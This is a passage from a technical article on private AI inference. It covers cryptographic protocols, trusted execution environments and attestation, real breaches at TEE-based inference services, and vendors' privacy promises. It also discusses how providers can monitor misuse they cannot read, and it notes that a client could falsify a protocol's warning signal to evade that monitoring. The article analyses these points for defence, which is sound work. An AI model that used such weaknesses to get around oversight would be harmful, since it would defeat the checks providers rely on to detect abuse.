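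Belfort says the preview is suitable only for test data. Testers have already run the system with their own keys, and future releases will generate a key on each user's device. Even then, the server could run a different model, because Bel-0 has no proof of correct computation.

### A public chatbot

A chatbot provider that assumes semi-honest clients is taking a large risk. If one client in a million cheats, a service with 50 million clients has 50 attackers, and one is enough to steal the model. When the provider blocks an account, the attacker can open another. Clients can also pool their answers, so a per-account query limit doesn't limit what a group can learn.

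No cryptographic protocol yet meets this need at scale. Client-malicious protocols have so far run only on image classifiers. Homomorphic evaluation would take a lot of storage, since Bel-0 needs about 45 GB of evaluation keys per secret key, or about 45 petabytes for a million users with their own keys. The preview also serves only one request at a time, although Belfort plans to serve several users at once in 2027.

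### Two institutions with a contract

Suppose a hospital has patient records, a university has a model, and they sign a contract for one study. Semi-honest security is more reasonable here than in the first scenario if the contract lets each side inspect the other's machines and software. An inspection can find a modified client, which the protocol messages alone would not reveal.

Medical research already relies heavily on contracts to protect data. Narasimhan describes platforms such as DataSHIELD, where hospitals keep their patient records but send summaries that the coordinating party can read. Only operational and contractual controls protect those summaries.

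Encrypting the summaries does little to protect them from a coordinator that holds the key. The coordinator's software may decrypt only the total, but the coordinator could also decrypt each hospital's contribution. Institutions that rely on the phrase "only the aggregate is decrypted" mistake a description of the software for a cryptographic guarantee. Threshold keys would prevent the coordinator from decrypting individual contributions on its own.

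A semi-honest definition still doesn't protect the result. Narasimhan warns that a malformed partial decryption can corrupt it without triggering an error. The institutions should also check what the protocol discloses by design. One of the protocols sends missing values unencrypted, and another decrypts the score of every candidate record to return only the best few.

All the published examples run every party inside one program, which therefore has access to all the key shares. A real deployment needs a separate process at each institution, with its own key share and a secure connection to the others. The packages don't supply that connection.

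### A model on another firm's servers

Most protocols in this field don't protect the weights of an owner that runs its model on someone else's servers, because they give the server the weights unencrypted. Client-malicious security would protect the weights from customers but still expose them to the operator. The operator can also open an account as a client, so the security definition has to cover one party acting in both roles. Multi-key homomorphic encryption covers this case only if the cloud follows the protocol.

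In practice, owners turn to confidential computing, which runs the model unencrypted inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). This is a hardware-protected part of a computer whose memory even the operating system can't read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how a model owner can deliver its weights:

1. The owner encrypts the weights and stores them on the operator's machines. The decryption key stays in a separate key service.
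2. The hardware measures the code loaded into the TEE and signs the measurements together with a fresh public key. The signed document is called an attestation.
3. The key service checks the signature and the measurements. If they match the approved code, it encrypts the decryption key under the fresh public key, so only that TEE can read it.

A client can send a prompt in much the same way, by checking the attestation and encrypting the prompt under the TEE's key.

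Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that using the cloud operator's own key service, though convenient for many owners, breaks the guarantee, because the operator could bypass the access rules and decrypt the weights. A thief who took over the owner's administrator account could also edit the rules. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* treats the key-release authority as a separate role and says the supplier of the confidential-computing software shouldn't hold production model keys unless it explicitly runs a trusted key-release service.

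The owner must also withdraw access from old versions of the code. Otherwise, an attacker could start a retired version with a known flaw, pass the check and receive the key.

### Trusting a chip maker instead of a hard problem

The security of a cryptographic protocol depends on the difficulty of certain mathematical problems, on well-chosen parameters and, if there are several servers, on the servers not colluding. Confidential computing requires the user to trust the chip maker, and to trust that the hardware isolates memory properly, that nobody tampered with it before delivery, and that the signing keys are safe. An attacker who stole a signing key could make an ordinary computer pass as a TEE and read every prompt sent to it.

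Confidential computing may require trust in several chip makers. Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU to support it, but the CPU still handles the plaintext prompt and the weights (Hazy Research, *Mind the Trust Gap*, 2025), so the CPU must be a TEE as well.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can hide both the prompt and the weights from the server's operator, and it runs the computation at a practical speed without polynomial approximations. In June 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged homomorphic encryption too immature for the scale and performance that AI inference requires. Bel-0 shows some progress since then, though with a small model at a low speed. Merbaum and colleagues accept that TEEs perform well but caution that the security guarantees of TEEs may not always hold in practice.

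In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the attested program is a generic loader that can run many models, so its measurements don't identify the weights. To rule out the substitution of a cheaper model, the attestation would also have to cover a fingerprint of the weights. If only one party builds the program, the others can't be sure it matches the published source code. A reproducible build solves this because each party can compile the code and compare the result.

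Even a correct attestation doesn't show that the attested code is safe. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes three recent problems:

- At Phala, which offers only TEE-based inference, attackers got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. The breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection.
- At NEAR AI, the TEE worked, but an attacker ran malicious code inside it in November 2026. An administrative function of the model-serving software had no password, and a bug in NEAR AI's own proxy let outside requests reach it. A volunteer review had noted the missing password in August.
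- Venice, which resells inference, advertised end-to-end encryption, but the key for encrypting replies travelled outside the encrypted part of the request. An insider at Venice could have substituted another key and read the replies.

Four volunteer reviews of Venice's code, including one by Miller, had missed the flaw. Cryptographic software has bugs too, as MPCGuard's tests showed. But a TEE holds the prompts and weights unencrypted, so a single flaw in the code inside it can expose all of them.

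### What live services promise

The largest services that promise private inference rely on this kind of hardware. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises users of its devices that personal data will be available to nobody but the user, "not even to Apple staff, not even during active processing", and that it will keep no data after it returns the response.

The service originally ran only on Apple's own chips, in its own data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* extends the same promise to machines in Google's cloud, with Intel processors, Nvidia graphics chips and Google's Titan security chip. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, hardware from at least two independent vendors must attest to the software. An attacker would have to defeat both, so the security relies on a kind of non-collusion assumption about chip makers. Apple devices accept only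 software that Apple has approved, and Apple has committed to publishing all of it for inspection. Apple planned to phase in the full protections during a summer preview.

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) promises users that nobody else, including Google, can access the data they process there. The supporting servers use AMD's TEE technology, while the models run on Google's TPU chips. Google designs those chips, operates the data centres and checks the servers' attestations against its own internal list. An outside auditor reviewed the system, and Google publishes fingerprints of the software, but in this first release users still have to trust Google for much of the promise that it can't see their data. Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence later.

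Google does use independent operators for one purpose, which is to relay the encrypted traffic so that Google's servers don't receive the user's network address. A relay operator and Google could link requests to users by pooling their records, but the relay alone couldn't read the prompts.

For businesses, Cohere aims to prevent all four parties on its list, including Cohere itself, from reading prompts or responses during inference. OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of customers on November 25, 2026. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026) reports that the service combines confidential computing with verifiable controls to isolate customer data while the model runs.

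### Monitoring, billing and legal access

A provider that can't read prompts can't easily tell whether someone is misusing its model. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this problem with FuseFSS and suggest requiring users to log in, limiting their queries, and auditing outputs at authorised points where the protocol reveals them. Auditing outputs suits an employer that receives its staff's results, but it doesn't help a public chatbot whose replies only the client can read.

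The protocol could instead compute a warning along with the reply. The ideal functionality would then change from (f_W(x), ⊥) to

F(x, W) = (f_W(x), g(x))

where g(x) tells the server, for example, which of eight categories the request falls into. This reveals up to three bits per request, and the definition of input privacy has to exclude them, as it does for a mail server that learns which messages are spam. An interactive protocol can deliver the warning straight to the server. In the homomorphic design, only the client can decrypt it, and a client with something to hide could report a different result.

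OpenAI takes a similar approach without this kind of cryptography. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, an automated system meant to catch misuse that shows only in patterns across several requests, such as repeated attempts to get around safeguards or coordination between accounts. The system reports only a narrowly defined signal about the type of activity, and OpenAI's staff don't see the prompts or replies.

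Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted by CBINEWS, points out that a system can't detect behaviour over time without retaining some data. In the formal definition, g would also have to depend on earlier requests, so the functionality would need a memory of them, and in a deployment someone has to store it. OpenAI's system can use data stored by the customer, or by OpenAI under the customer's keys. Anthropic announced a programme in September 2026 that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's keys. According to 凤凰网, the programme's automated warnings go directly to the customer, with no manual review by Anthropic's staff. Both arrangements suit companies that will investigate their own employees, but they work less well when the customer itself is misusing the model.

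Billing requires less information than monitoring. A provider that charges by the token needs the token count, which the server usually learns anyway. If the client pads its prompts, the provider can charge for the padded length. The provider doesn't need to know which customer sent a request. In Google's system, a separate server authenticates the device, enforces usage limits and issues an anonymous access token. The device then presents this token with its request. A paid service could sell such access tokens in advance.

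The forum post *private ai clouds are the future of inference* argues that nobody can use a subpoena to obtain user queries from a provider that can't read them. This is true of the contents of past queries if the provider kept no readable copy. The provider can still hand over account details, payments, request times and message sizes, and a court can demand the prompts from the customer. A court might also order the provider to install software that records future prompts. With a TEE, this would change the code's measurements, so clients would refuse to connect unless the provider approved the new version. Apple could approve such a version for its devices, but it has committed to publishing all the software, which would give researchers a chance to notice.
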